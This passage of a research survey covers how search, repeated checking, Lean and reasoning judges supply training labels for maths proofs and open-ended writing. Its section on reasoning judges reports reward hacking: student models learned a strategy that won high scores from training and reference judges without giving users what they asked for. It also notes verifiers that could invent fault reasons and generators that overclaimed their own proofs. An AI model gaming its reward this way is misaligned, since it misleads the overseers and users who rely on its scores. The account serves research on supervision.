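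Yu and colleagues traced 77% to 89% of the search's failures to steps where the model had proposed one or more workable paths and the scorer rejected them all. The risk of such an error grows with the length of the solution. If the scorer keeps at least one workable path 95% of the time at each step, a workable path remains after 20 steps only 36% of the time. Plain sampling avoids this problem because it never discards an unfinished solution.

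Their measure suits the production of training labels, where an answer key can identify the correct solution among the 32. So a developer with a reliable checker and a large budget may do better to sample widely than to rely on a scorer to guide the search. The result does not fully apply to MCTS, which can return to a branch it neglected earlier. rStar-Math also used the answer key to keep correcting the step values as the search went on.

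*DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared Monte Carlo tree search with ordinary reinforcement learning at almost equal compute. Training started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been through 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning and averaged 61.70% on six maths benchmarks. Another 325 ordinary steps raised the average to 61.78% and used 326 GPU hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). Extending this to 1,875 steps and 1,883 GPU hours raised it to only 62.02%. With tree search inside the training loop, 50 steps and 330 GPU hours raised the starting model's average to 62.95%.

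The tree search beat ordinary training by about one point, but only after several changes to how it scored and selected steps. The first, simplest version lowered the average to 60.27%. One of the more useful features handles groups in which every answer fails by training the model against the wrong solution it was most confident in. Choosing a wrong solution at random instead gave 62.09%.

### Proofs that a computer can check

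Maths problems with a numerical answer are only a small part of mathematics. DeepSeek left proofs out of its training data because it is hard to tell whether they are correct. Software can reliably check proofs written in a formal language such as Lean, a proof assistant that verifies every step against the rules of logic.

Formal proofs also remove some difficulties of searching over sentences. Take the claim that $n^2+n$ is even for every whole number $n$. A first step might be to consider even and odd $n$ separately. Lean confirms that the step is legal and lists the two remaining goals, one for each case. When no goals remain, the proof is complete. As in a board game, the current position is always known exactly, illegal moves are impossible, and the rules define a win. But the number of possible steps is still unlimited, so the search needs a network to suggest promising ones.

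Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), applies AlphaZero's approach to this setting. Training it required a very large supply of problems in Lean, so the researchers had a language model translate them from ordinary mathematical text. According to DAIR.AI's summary of the paper, the model turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof then used reinforcement learning to learn to find proofs of these statements, according to a Nature Asia press release (2025).

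The problems did not need to come with solutions. A mistranslated problem also does less harm than a wrong answer key, because it is still a precise statement and any proof Lean accepts is a valid proof of it. An accurate translation matters far more when someone wants the answer to the original problem, because Lean cannot check whether the formal version means the same thing.

For especially hard problems, AlphaProof trains again before it answers. It generates many variants of the target problem and learns from its attempts to prove them, according to *Nature publishes AlphaProof* (Particle News). This offers a way to get labels when the model has practically no chance of proving the target, as in the bottom rows of the coverage table, and more attempts at it would produce none. Some of the variants are easier, and every proof that Lean accepts is a correct label that may teach a step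 the target also needs.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the competition. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, it solved four of the six problems. Google DeepMind (2024) announced this as the first AI performance at silver-medal level. The systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others, while human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

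These results measure the whole system, including search and days of extra training. They are evidence that extra compute and a perfect checker can together solve very hard problems, but they don't show how much of that ability the trained network keeps when it answers in one pass. Nature Asia reports that the researchers also note limits on other kinds of difficult problems outside competitions.

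### Does training add ability or make it reliable?

In sampling and filtering, the teacher is the student with many tries and a checker. With $k$ tries, the teacher solves a share of the problems equal to the student's pass@k. Training is supposed to raise pass@1, the student's accuracy with a single answer, towards that level. But the next round's teacher will be better than the last only if pass@k rises too.

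Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually reduced the share of problems a model could solve given many tries. They tested models on maths, programming and questions about images. The RLVR-trained models did better with one try or a few, but the original models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems before RLVR than after it, given 128 tries each time. In one training run, the share of problems solved in one try rose while the share solved within 256 tries fell.

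Training can raise a model's accuracy with one try while reducing the number of problems it can solve with many tries. In an invented example with two problems, the model solves one 10% of the time and the other 2% of the time before training. After training, it solves the easier one 60% of the time and never solves the harder one. Its average accuracy with one try rises from 6% to 30%. With 256 tries, the untrained model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model can solve only the easier one.

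*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that the losses occur on problems like the harder one, which the untrained model solves occasionally, but too rarely for a correct solution to appear reliably in the small groups of answers used for training. At one success in 100, for example, a group of 16 contains no correct answer 85% of the time, although 256 tries would include one 92% of the time. Training on other problems can then make the rare solution less likely, with no correct answer to reinforce it. The paper proposes reinforcing only problems with enough correct solutions and keeping the model close to its original behaviour on the risky ones. In a test with 3,000 problems, this preserved rare solutions that ordinary GRPO lost.

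Yue and colleagues also found that the trained models' solutions already had a reasonable probability under the untrained models. They concluded that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without giving it new ways to reason. Across six reinforcement learning algorithms, the trained models' accuracy with one try stayed far below the untrained model's pass@256, so they fell well short of the matching bar.

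One weakness of pass@k as a measure of ability is that a model can guess. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so picking numbers at random would solve 23% of the problems in 256 tries and 64% in 1,024. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare correct answers on difficult AIME 2024 problems. The untrained model produced at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model did so for four of six. Their programming results are stronger evidence, because guessing is very unlikely to produce a program that passes a full set of tests.

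The choice of $k$ also matters. A language model gives almost every string of text some tiny probability, so with enough tries it would write any proof. Suppose training raised the chance of solving a problem from one in a million to one in ten. The model could already produce the solution before training, but too rarely for anyone to use it. Pass@256 would rise from 0.03% to nearly 100%, which would look like a new ability. Pass@256 can show which problems are within reach of a teacher with 256 tries and a perfect checker, but not whether the model could recognise its correct answer without the checker.

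The main reply to Yue and colleagues is that the training they studied was too short. In 2025, Nvidia researchers reported in *ProRL* that prolonged reinforcement learning produced models that beat their starting model across a wide range of $k$, including on some tasks where the starting model failed every attempt. Cai and colleagues cite *ProRL* as evidence that long, carefully controlled training can extend what a model can solve. However, the starting model in *ProRL* had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so it began with help from a stronger teacher.

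Longer training also brings diminishing returns. The model that Wu, Xuan and colleagues used for their tree search came from this prolonged training. By their figures, the first 2,000 steps took 16,000 GPU hours and raised average accuracy from 49.5% to 60.1%, while the next 1,000 steps took 8,000 GPU hours and added 1.6 points. These scores are for a single try, so they can't settle the dispute about pass@k.

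An experiment that Cai and colleagues published in June 2026 partly supports both sides. Across five models, ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 on three maths benchmarks by half a point, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. They then added a small amount of outside teaching. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues found problems that the model solved only after dozens of tries or not at all in 256. They trained it on worked solutions to 20 of these problems, then continued with reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 ended 9.8 points higher than for the untrained models.

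The limit can be moved, but doing so took solutions that the student had not written. These worked solutions followed a pattern that included exploring several approaches and checking for mistakes, and part of the gain may come from the student picking up these habits.

Training on a stronger teacher's solutions can improve a model much more than reinforcement learning does. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Qwen2.5-32B reached 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The same model reached 72.6% when it was instead fine-tuned on solutions generated with DeepSeek-R1.

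### Can search in games teach mathematics?

Board games supply unlimited positions, exact rules and strong search programs, so their search records would be an easy source of reasoning practice if the lessons carried over to other subjects. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, using Connect Four, Domineering, a simplified Othello and a small game called Tic-Tac-Chess. For each game, they trained a network through self-play and recorded its searches, which used 50 simulations per move. They then turned each record into a written comparison of the chosen move, an alternative and a likely reply, and replayed the moves to check that the description was accurate. A fifth of the examples were simple questions about the board, such as which moves were legal.

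During training, the student received a position and wrote its own answer. A frozen copy of the same language model also received the search record, and the student learned to match that copy's probabilities for each token. Although Qwen3-4B-Base trained only on games, its average score across six maths benchmarks rose from 24.1% to 36.6%. Its win rate in games it had not trained on rose from 15% to 45%.

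As a control, Molfetta and colleagues repeated the training with records from a simple rule-following program that did no search. These are the average maths scores:

| Model | Before | Records without search | Records with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 | 33.9 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 48.3 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 74.9 | 74.9 | 75.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5 | 19.3 | 19.2 |

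For Qwen3-4B-Base, 9.8 of the 12.5 points came from training that involved no search, and the search records added 2.7. For the other three models, the difference between training on records with and without search was less than half a point. Qwen3-4B-Base was the only one of the four that had not already been fine-tuned as an assistant. Untuned models like it have made large gains in maths even from random rewards, so much of its improvement may have come from learning to set out its reasoning and finish its answers. The search records helped its play more than its maths, since its win rate in unfamiliar games was 45% with them and 35% without.

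## Can extra checking effort replace human graders of proofs?

AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, but mathematicians mostly write theirs in ordinary language, which Lean cannot check. There is also no answer key to compare these proofs with, so somebody has to read them and look for mistakes.

Language models are still unreliable at grading proofs. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 888 machine-written proofs of university-level mathematics that experts had marked. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, accepted 79% of the valid proofs and rejected 73% of the flawed ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs and rejected 38% of the flawed ones. GPT-5.5's rejection rate for flawed proofs fell to 55% when the researchers counted only rejections whose reasons agreed with the experts'.

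A reader who misses a mistake in a proof may find it on a second reading, so one way to catch more mistakes is to check each proof many times. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a November 2025 paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used repeated checks to produce training labels for a model that both writes and grades proofs. People graded proofs in the early rounds of training, but in the last two rounds all the labels came from the model's own repeated checks.

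### Training a model to find faults

The team collected 17,503 contest problems and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematical experts scored a sample of these proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound one with small errors or omissions, and 0 to one with a fatal error or gap.

The *verifier* reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution. It writes an analysis that lists any faults and ends with a score $s'$. If the experts' score was $s$, its reward is

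$$1-|s'-s|,$$

so scoring a worthless proof at 0.5 earns half the reward.

A verifier can earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof 0 and inventing the reasons. To prevent this, DeepSeek had experts also grade a sample of the verifier's analyses, and trained a *meta-verifier* to predict those grades. The meta-verifier judges whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. DeepSeek then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The average grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier supplied both the reward and these grades, so part of the rise may come from the verifier learning to suit the meta-verifier's grading. Kong and colleagues tested a similar reward against experts' verdicts. On 94 held-out proofs, a verifier rewarded for its reasons as well as its verdicts rejected 72% of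 the flawed proofs, compared with 67% for one rewarded for verdicts alone, a difference of only a handful of proofs.

The *generator*, which starts from the verifier's weights, learns to write proofs that the verifier scores highly. It must also grade its own proof. At first it tended to call its work correct even when the verifier could easily find faults. Its reward is

$$0.76\,R_{\text{proof}}+0.24\,R_{\text{self}},$$

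where $R_{\text{proof}}$ is the verifier's score for the proof, and $R_{\text{self}}$ is high when the generator's own score matches the verifier's and its reasons hold up. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the generator admits the faults and nothing if it claims the proof is perfect.

### Labels without graders

As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, and the verifier needs labelled examples of them to keep the generation-verification gap open. DeepSeek's automatic procedure labels each new proof as follows:

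1. The verifier writes $n$ independent analyses.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault (a score of 0 or 0.5), the model writes $m$ reviews. The analysis stands if a majority of the reviews confirm its findings.
3. If at least $k$ of the analyses with the lowest score stand, that score becomes the label. If no reported fault survives review in any analysis, the label is 1. Otherwise the procedure discards the proof or sends it to a human expert.

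Suppose $n=16$ and $k=2$, and the analyses give eleven scores of 1, three of 0.5 and two of 0. If both analyses that gave a 0 pass review, the label is 0. If only one of them passes, the proof gets no automatic label, even if all three analyses that gave a 0.5 pass. If all five analyses that gave a score below 1 fail review, the label is 1.

The repetition matters because a single analysis may easily miss a subtle fault. If each analysis catches it 20% of the time, the chance that at least one of 16 independent analyses does so is

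$$1-0.8^{16}\approx 97\%.$$

A majority vote among the 16 would almost always miss it. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that rejecting a proof when any check reported a flaw worked better as they added checks, while majority voting hardly improved. However, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) points out that rejecting a proof for any reported flaw also rejects more correct proofs as checks are added. If each check of a correct proof reports a nonexistent flaw 5% of the time, at least one of 16 will do so 56% of the time.

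DeepSeek's reviews are there to remove these false alarms. Suppose each reported fault gets five reviews, each right 80% of the time, so that their majority is right 94% of the time. With 16 analyses, $k=2$, and no distinction between scores of 0 and 0.5, the outcomes are:

| Proof | Labelled flawed | No automatic label | Labelled correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 83.3% | 13.2% | 3.5% |
| Correct | 0.1% | 4.4% | 95.5% |

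These labels are far better than labels from a single analysis, which would miss the flaw 80% of the time. A verifier trained on them can learn to catch in one analysis the flaws that used to take many, and the next round of repeated checks then starts with a more accurate verifier.

The example assumes that reviewing a reported fault is easier than finding one, and there is good evidence for this. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-120b judge research-level proofs as a whole, and then judge specific errors that someone might allege in them. On a scale of how well its scores separated good cases from bad, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model reached 0.68 on whole proofs and 0.90 on alleged errors. When both methods could reject at most 5% of the valid proofs, searching for errors and then checking each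 one rejected 58% of the flawed proofs, while voting rejected 36%.

### Faults that repetition cannot find

If a proof has a fault that the verifier cannot detect, the procedure labels the proof correct however many times the verifier checks it. Training on that label then teaches the next verifier to accept the same fault.

Kong and colleagues' results suggest this is a large part of the problem. One pass of their best verifier missed 23% of the flawed proofs. If its misses were independent, all eight passes would miss a given flawed proof less than once in 100,000 times. When the researchers accepted a proof only if all eight passes accepted it, they still missed 15%. So about two thirds of the flawed proofs that got past one check got past eight. The share of valid proofs accepted fell only from 81% to 79%, which also shows how much the passes agreed.

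Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculated how much such agreement weakens repeated checking. In his model, each wrong answer has its own chance of passing a check. The wrong answers that survive several checks are mostly those with a high chance of passing, so later checks catch a smaller share of them. In one of his examples, half of the answers are wrong and a single check misses 30% of them on average. After ten independent checks, about six in a million accepted answers would be wrong, but with a correlation of 0.3 between checks, 1.8% would be.

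If a verifier cannot detect some faults, extra checking cannot make all its labels correct. For example, suppose it checks 100 correct proofs and 100 flawed ones, and ten of the flawed proofs contain only undetectable faults. Even with unlimited checking and no false alarms, it labels 110 proofs correct, and 9% of those labels are wrong. Training the generator could make this worse, because a proof with an undetectable fault earns the same score as a correct one, so training reinforces both.

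Prompting a model to check a proof in different ways can reveal errors that repeating the same check misses. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, searched for a varied set of prompts that would get gpt-oss-120b to find the errors in 140 flawed proofs. One prompt told the model to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was substantial. Twelve prompts together found all but three of the errors, while the strictest single prompt found 108. The search used these same 140 proofs, so the result shows that the model could find the errors, but not that the prompts would do as well on new proofs. The prompts also rejected up to 37% of correct proofs, and the researchers had to build a second, more balanced set of prompts for ordinary grading.

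Nie and colleagues' method splits a proof into smaller and smaller parts and looks for errors in each. It found a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 50 years. Human readers and 12 rounds of review by models from Anthropic and OpenAI had missed the mistake.

### Who graded the results?

DeepSeekMath-V2 did very well in competitions, but experts graded only some of its tests:

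| Test | How the model worked | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam 2024 | Long search | Experts | 118 of 120 points |
| IMO 2025 | Long search | Experts | 5 of 6 problems |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | Long search | Experts | 4 of 6 problems, plus part of another |
| IMO-ProofBench | Long search | Experts | Ahead of Google DeepMind's Deep Think on the basic half, competitive on the advanced half |
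| 91 in-house problems | One attempt | Its own verifier | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| IMO Shortlist 2024 | Up to 8 successive attempts | Its own verifier | Better with more attempts |

The best human score on that year's Putnam, an undergraduate competition in North America, was 90. The expert grades are strong evidence that the whole system works. The search began with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof. In each round it took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight analyses, and wrote a new proof from every pair. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds, by which point it could have written more than 8,000 proofs. Every proof the experts marked fully correct had passed all 64 checks. When the model did not fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its proofs.

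But experts did not grade the results that would show what the student can do with its ordinary compute. In the one-attempt test, the verifier that had supplied the generator's rewards also graded its proofs against those of GPT-5 and Gemini. The comparison favours DeepSeek's generator because only it had been trained to satisfy this verifier. The competition results don't isolate the effect of the automatic labels, because Shao, Luo and colleagues report no run that stopped before the last two rounds or kept human graders for them.

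They say that quality checks found the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they give no figure. Agreement with experts is also an imperfect measure, because experts make mistakes. Huang, Tang and colleagues examined 20 proofs that graders had marked correct and GPT-5 had rejected under repeated checking. Nine contained a critical error that the graders had missed, nine had minor errors, and GPT-5's objections to the other two were nonsense. When the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B did the checking, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense.

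Agreement with experts can also improve for the wrong reasons. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, studied the Open Proof Corpus, a collection of proofs with human grades. They matched 65% of those grades with a rule that didn't involve checking the mathematics. The rule was to reject any proof whose problem mentioned a triangle, accept any other proof that contained a row of three dashes, and reject the rest. Models often fail at geometry, and OpenAI's models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, tend to separate sections with dashes.

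Mahdavi and colleagues then trained a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B on the corpus. On a separate set of competition proofs, the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 23% to 54%. On problems with known final answers, the share of accepted solutions with the right answer went from 60% to 63%, which is within the noise. The researchers suspect that the model had mostly learned to notice poor style, such as missing justifications, rather than to follow the mathematics better. DeepSeek's verifier is a far larger model with different training, so it may not share this weakness. A similar test could show whether it does.

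### Taking the labels from Lean

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to label proofs written in ordinary language. A Claude model writes each proof as numbered steps, each with a sentence of English and the matching step in Lean. The model gets no feedback from Lean, because it would then fix the mistakes that the researchers want to collect. Lean then checks the steps in order. Those before the first failure count as correct, and the rest as incorrect. Another model call tries to separate mathematical errors from mere errors in the Lean code, and checks that the English and the Lean agree.

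This produced 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps and no human labels. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to judge the English alone. For comparison, they trained it for the same number of updates on PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human step labels. Each benchmark has its own measure of accuracy:

| Benchmark | Before training | Human labels | Lean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
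| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

The labels from Lean did better than the human labels on four of the five benchmarks. One of these four, LeanPRM-Bench, comes from the same procedure as the training data, so the other three are better evidence. The human labels cover short solutions to maths problems rather than proofs, and they did better on ProcessBench, which consists of short solutions. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not train on the same proofs with labels from a language model, so they cannot tell how much of the gain comes from Lean and how much from training on proofs. The gain was modest when the trained verifier was used to choose among 16 olympiad proofs. It picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, against 32.4% for a random choice.

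Lean's labels are also uncertain, mainly when they mark a proof as incorrect. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 check 99 proofs without seeing the labels. It disputed one of the 52 labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. A step that Lean accepts is certainly valid in its formal version, but a rejected step may be sound mathematics that was wrongly coded. The researchers removed the types of error where this happened most, but in the two largest remaining types, Opus 5 still considered 13 of 30 supposedly faulty steps to be sound. DeepSeek's procedure has the opposite weakness, because a score of 1 means only that nobody found a fault, while a low score rests on a specific fault that survived review.

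### Keeping a few human graders

In Yang, Wang and colleagues' *ProofVerifier* (2026), people check the labelling process instead of every label. DeepSeek-R1 judges each proof three times, and GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge it once each. The researchers keep a proof only if all five verdicts agree. They also group the proofs by the source of the problem, the model that wrote the proof, and the instructions it followed. People then check samples from each group in three rounds, covering up to about 2.5% of its proofs. The researchers discard the whole group if agreement falls below 75% in the first round, 80% in the second or 90% in the third.

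The finished training set has 20,904 proofs, including some with human solutions or grades. The checking took under 100 hours, while the researchers estimate that grading everything by hand would have taken at least 1,200. In the groups that passed, the unanimous verdicts matched human verdicts 94.3% of the time on average.

Training on this set raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 72.5% to 82.4% on 238 proofs graded by people. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two of the models that supplied the labels, scored about 75% with single verdicts. But on the Open Proof Corpus, the trained model scored 81.3% and Gemini 82.7%, so its lead over Gemini did not carry over to proofs from another source. Yang and colleagues did not compare the trained model with all five verdicts combined.

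Only 18 of the 30 groups passed the human checks. In the other 12, five unanimous verdicts from three models did not agree with people often enough, which could not be detected from the models' agreement alone.

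## Can a judge that thinks longer supervise open-ended writing?

A proof is either valid or invalid, even if a grader misjudges it, but much of what people ask language models to write, such as stories, essays or advice, has no single right answer. Because there is no final answer for a program to match or a vote to count, developers have another language model judge the writing. An ordinary judge reads the request and the response and gives a score immediately. A *reasoning judge* spends extra inference compute on the label by writing out an analysis before scoring, perhaps checking the response against each thing the user asked for.

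Open-ended writing has no answer key, so the judge's taste is the only training signal. Extra thought can remove a judge's careless errors, but it may leave a consistent mistake in place, as extra samples in a majority vote may. Suppose one essay deserves 1 point more than another, but the judge adds 2 points for a confident tone, which only the worse essay has. If each score also has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the judge picks the worse essay 64% of the time when it reads each essay once, and 92% of the time when it averages 16 readings of each.

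Reasoning can do more than averaging can. If a judge writes out its criteria and tone is not among them, it may stop giving extra credit for tone.

### Does thinking make judges agree with people?

Thinking makes judges less susceptible to bias. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested how consistent a model's verdicts were under common biases, such as favouring whichever response comes first or whichever one other people supposedly prefer. Excluding the bias towards long responses, average consistency was 83% to 91% without thinking and 91% to 94% with it. Without thinking, consistency was lowest for the length bias, at 74%.

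Judges also differ in what they favour. Of the five models in *Judging the Judges* (2026), most preferred longer responses, and only Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. When the longer response was more complete, all five chose it at least 88% of the time. Students trained by judges with different length preferences would therefore learn different styles, even if the judges all recognised obvious omissions.

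Agreement with human taste is much lower, and reasoning gives judges little or no advantage there. In *LitBench* (2025), a test of creative writing, the best judge without special training matched people's choice between two stories 73% of the time. Judges trained on human preferences did better, but on newly generated stories they still disagreed with people 40% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In *UniCreative* (2026), a judge that reasons from criteria it writes for each request reached 80.7% on a benchmark where the best plain scoring models reached about 78%. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) found that judges that write out their verdicts did better on mathematical reasoning, but plain scoring models were better at judging preferences overall.

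These benchmarks use fixed responses, but training keeps shifting the student's responses toward whatever raises its score. The student may then produce kinds of writing that no benchmark contains.

### Training students under both kinds of judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested what happens then. To measure quality separately from the judge used in training, they used a stronger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge. It ran at its highest reasoning effort setting and gave each response a whole-number score from 0 to 9 for following instructions, helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness. The requests came from Tulu 3, a public collection of varied instructions.

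The researchers used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller judges from Qwen3 models. The ordinary judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to predict the score directly. The reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion, first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. They then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

$$1-\frac{(\hat s-s)^2}{81},$$

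where $s$ is the reference judge's score and $\hat s$ is the trained judge's. An invalid score earned −1.

Each judge then supplied the rewards for training three students: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. The students trained on about 117,000 new requests for up to 1,200 steps. Both the training judge and the reference judge periodically scored their responses to 1,000 test requests. Thinking made the labels compute-intensive. A run took about 120 hours, and the reasoning judge used as many GPUs as the student's training did.

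With ordinary judges, most students eventually got the full 9 points from the judge that trained them, while the reference judge's scores rose at first and then fell badly. This is *reward hacking*, in which the student scores well on the training reward without doing the intended task well. With larger judges, the reference judge's scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell. Penalizing students for straying from the original model did not prevent the fall either.

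With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, both sets of scores kept rising. The reference judge's scores improved slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up. (The smallest reasoning judge only softened the decline.)

The judges' accuracy on fixed responses would not have predicted this. The table shows how well several of them agreed with the reference judge before training any students, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance:

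| Training judge | Agreement | Reference judge's scores for the students |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, ordinary | 87.8 | Fell after a peak |
| 14B, ordinary, with written criteria | 89.7 | Reward hacking again |
| 8B, reasoning, no imitation | 86.0 | Reward hacking again |
| 4B, reasoning, with imitation | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, with imitation | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The reference judge wrote a separate list of criteria for each request. These criteria gave the 14-billion-parameter judge the highest agreement in the table, but its students still ended up hacking the reward. The judges in the third and fourth rows had almost identical agreement but opposite results.

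The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that developers have to test a judge's robustness after a student has trained against it. It adds that certifying that a judge will remain accurate under such training is an open problem.

### What the successful students had learned

Liu and colleagues read the high-scoring responses and found that the students had learned to write what the judge scores highly. They inspected more than 100 responses from the Llama student trained by the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, and all of them used the same strategy, which earned high scores without giving users what they had asked for. The reference judge's instructions already contained rules against responses written to win high scores, because earlier trials had produced some. The researchers added rules against this strategy, but the judge still gave high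 scores to responses that used it.

The strategy also worked on other judges. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a popular benchmark with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as judge, this 8-billion-parameter student scored 89.6%, behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% but ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. A second Llama student, trained by a judge that compared pairs of responses, also relied on influencing the judge. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. The two Qwen students scored lower on this benchmark, so the strategy did not carry over equally from every student.

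The late surge in scores was therefore not a gain in quality. The slow rise before it may have included some real improvement, but only model judges scored those responses, so the experiment doesn't show how much.

The reasoning judges' students probably fooled the reference judge, when the ordinary judges' students did not, because the reasoning judges had been trained to imitate it. A judge that learns to reproduce the reference judge's reasoning also reproduces the reasoning that leads it to praise bad responses, so a response that satisfies the trained judge tends to satisfy the reference judge too. An ordinary judge has weaknesses of its own, and its student finds those first. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without the imitation stage, the students exploited weaknesses that the reference judge did not share, much as the ordinary judges' students had.

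Judges that reasoned longer also supervised better. The researchers trained 8-billion-parameter judges to imitate the reference judge at three levels of effort. The judges' analyses averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens, and their agreement with the reference judge was 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3, respectively. Students of the low-effort judge hacked the reward most severely, those of the medium-effort judge did better, and those of the high-effort judge scored highest with the reference judge. However, the low-effort judge also had about a quarter less training data. Longer reasoning brought the judges closer to the reference judge, but the reference judge had a weakness that its own longest reasoning did not expose.

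The successful judges also depended on a much larger model for their training. In the experiment's closest test of whether extra reasoning alone can produce good labels for writing, Qwen3 models that judged with reasoning but without this training improved the students very little.

### Merging several attempts into one

A model could instead use its extra compute to work out what a good response would contain, which makes judging easier. In *Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2025), the student wrote eight responses to each request. A frozen copy of the original model then merged all eight into one reference answer without seeing the request, resolving contradictions and filling in what some responses had left out.

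For maths problems, the student earned a reward when its final answer matched the merged one. For open-ended requests, the frozen copy turned the merged answer into a list of yes-or-no criteria, and GPT-4o decided which of them each response met. The reward was the share it met,

$$R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\text{the response meets criterion } i],$$

so a response that met six criteria out of eight earned 0.75.

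The researchers tested the method on MATH-500, where the students trained on the test questions without the answers, and on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. These are scores out of 100, with a standard error of about 1 point on HealthBench and 2 on MATH-500:

| Model and test | One response, before | Merged response, before | One response, after |
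|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, HealthBench | 35 | 39 | 43 |
| Qwen 3 4B, HealthBench | 39 | 42 | 43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HealthBench | 29 | 32 | 38 |
| Gemma 3 4B, MATH-500 | 70 | 74 | 78 |
| Qwen 3 4B, MATH-500 | 78 | 81 | 83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 42 | 52 | 56 |

Every student's single responses scored higher than its original teacher's merged ones, which would count as surpassing the teacher. But Qwen's lead disappeared in a separate comparison, where the untrained model's merged responses scored 44 on HealthBench and 86 on MATH-500, both higher than the trained model's single responses. Gemma and Llama stayed ahead, but by no more than 3 points. Matching the teacher is still useful because, according to the ICML conference summary of *Compute as Teacher*, the trained model uses a ninth of the compute at test time, generating one response instead of eight plus a merged one.

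Unlike voting, merging can reject the most common answer. The merged answer differed from the majority on about 5% to 7% of questions and was right in 82% to 86% of those cases. (An earlier version of the paper reported 14% disagreement.) The current figures imply that merging should be at least three points more accurate than voting. It was five points better for Qwen, but only one point better for Gemma and no better for Llama.

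On about 1% of questions, the merged answer was right even though all eight attempts were wrong. In one case the attempts had to divide $\frac{1}{137}+2i$ by $\frac{1}{137}$, which gives $1+274i$. One attempt left a 137 in the denominator and another multiplied only part of the expression. Given all the attempts together, the model identified these errors and solved the problem correctly. Careless errors like these vary between attempts, so comparing attempts exposes them.

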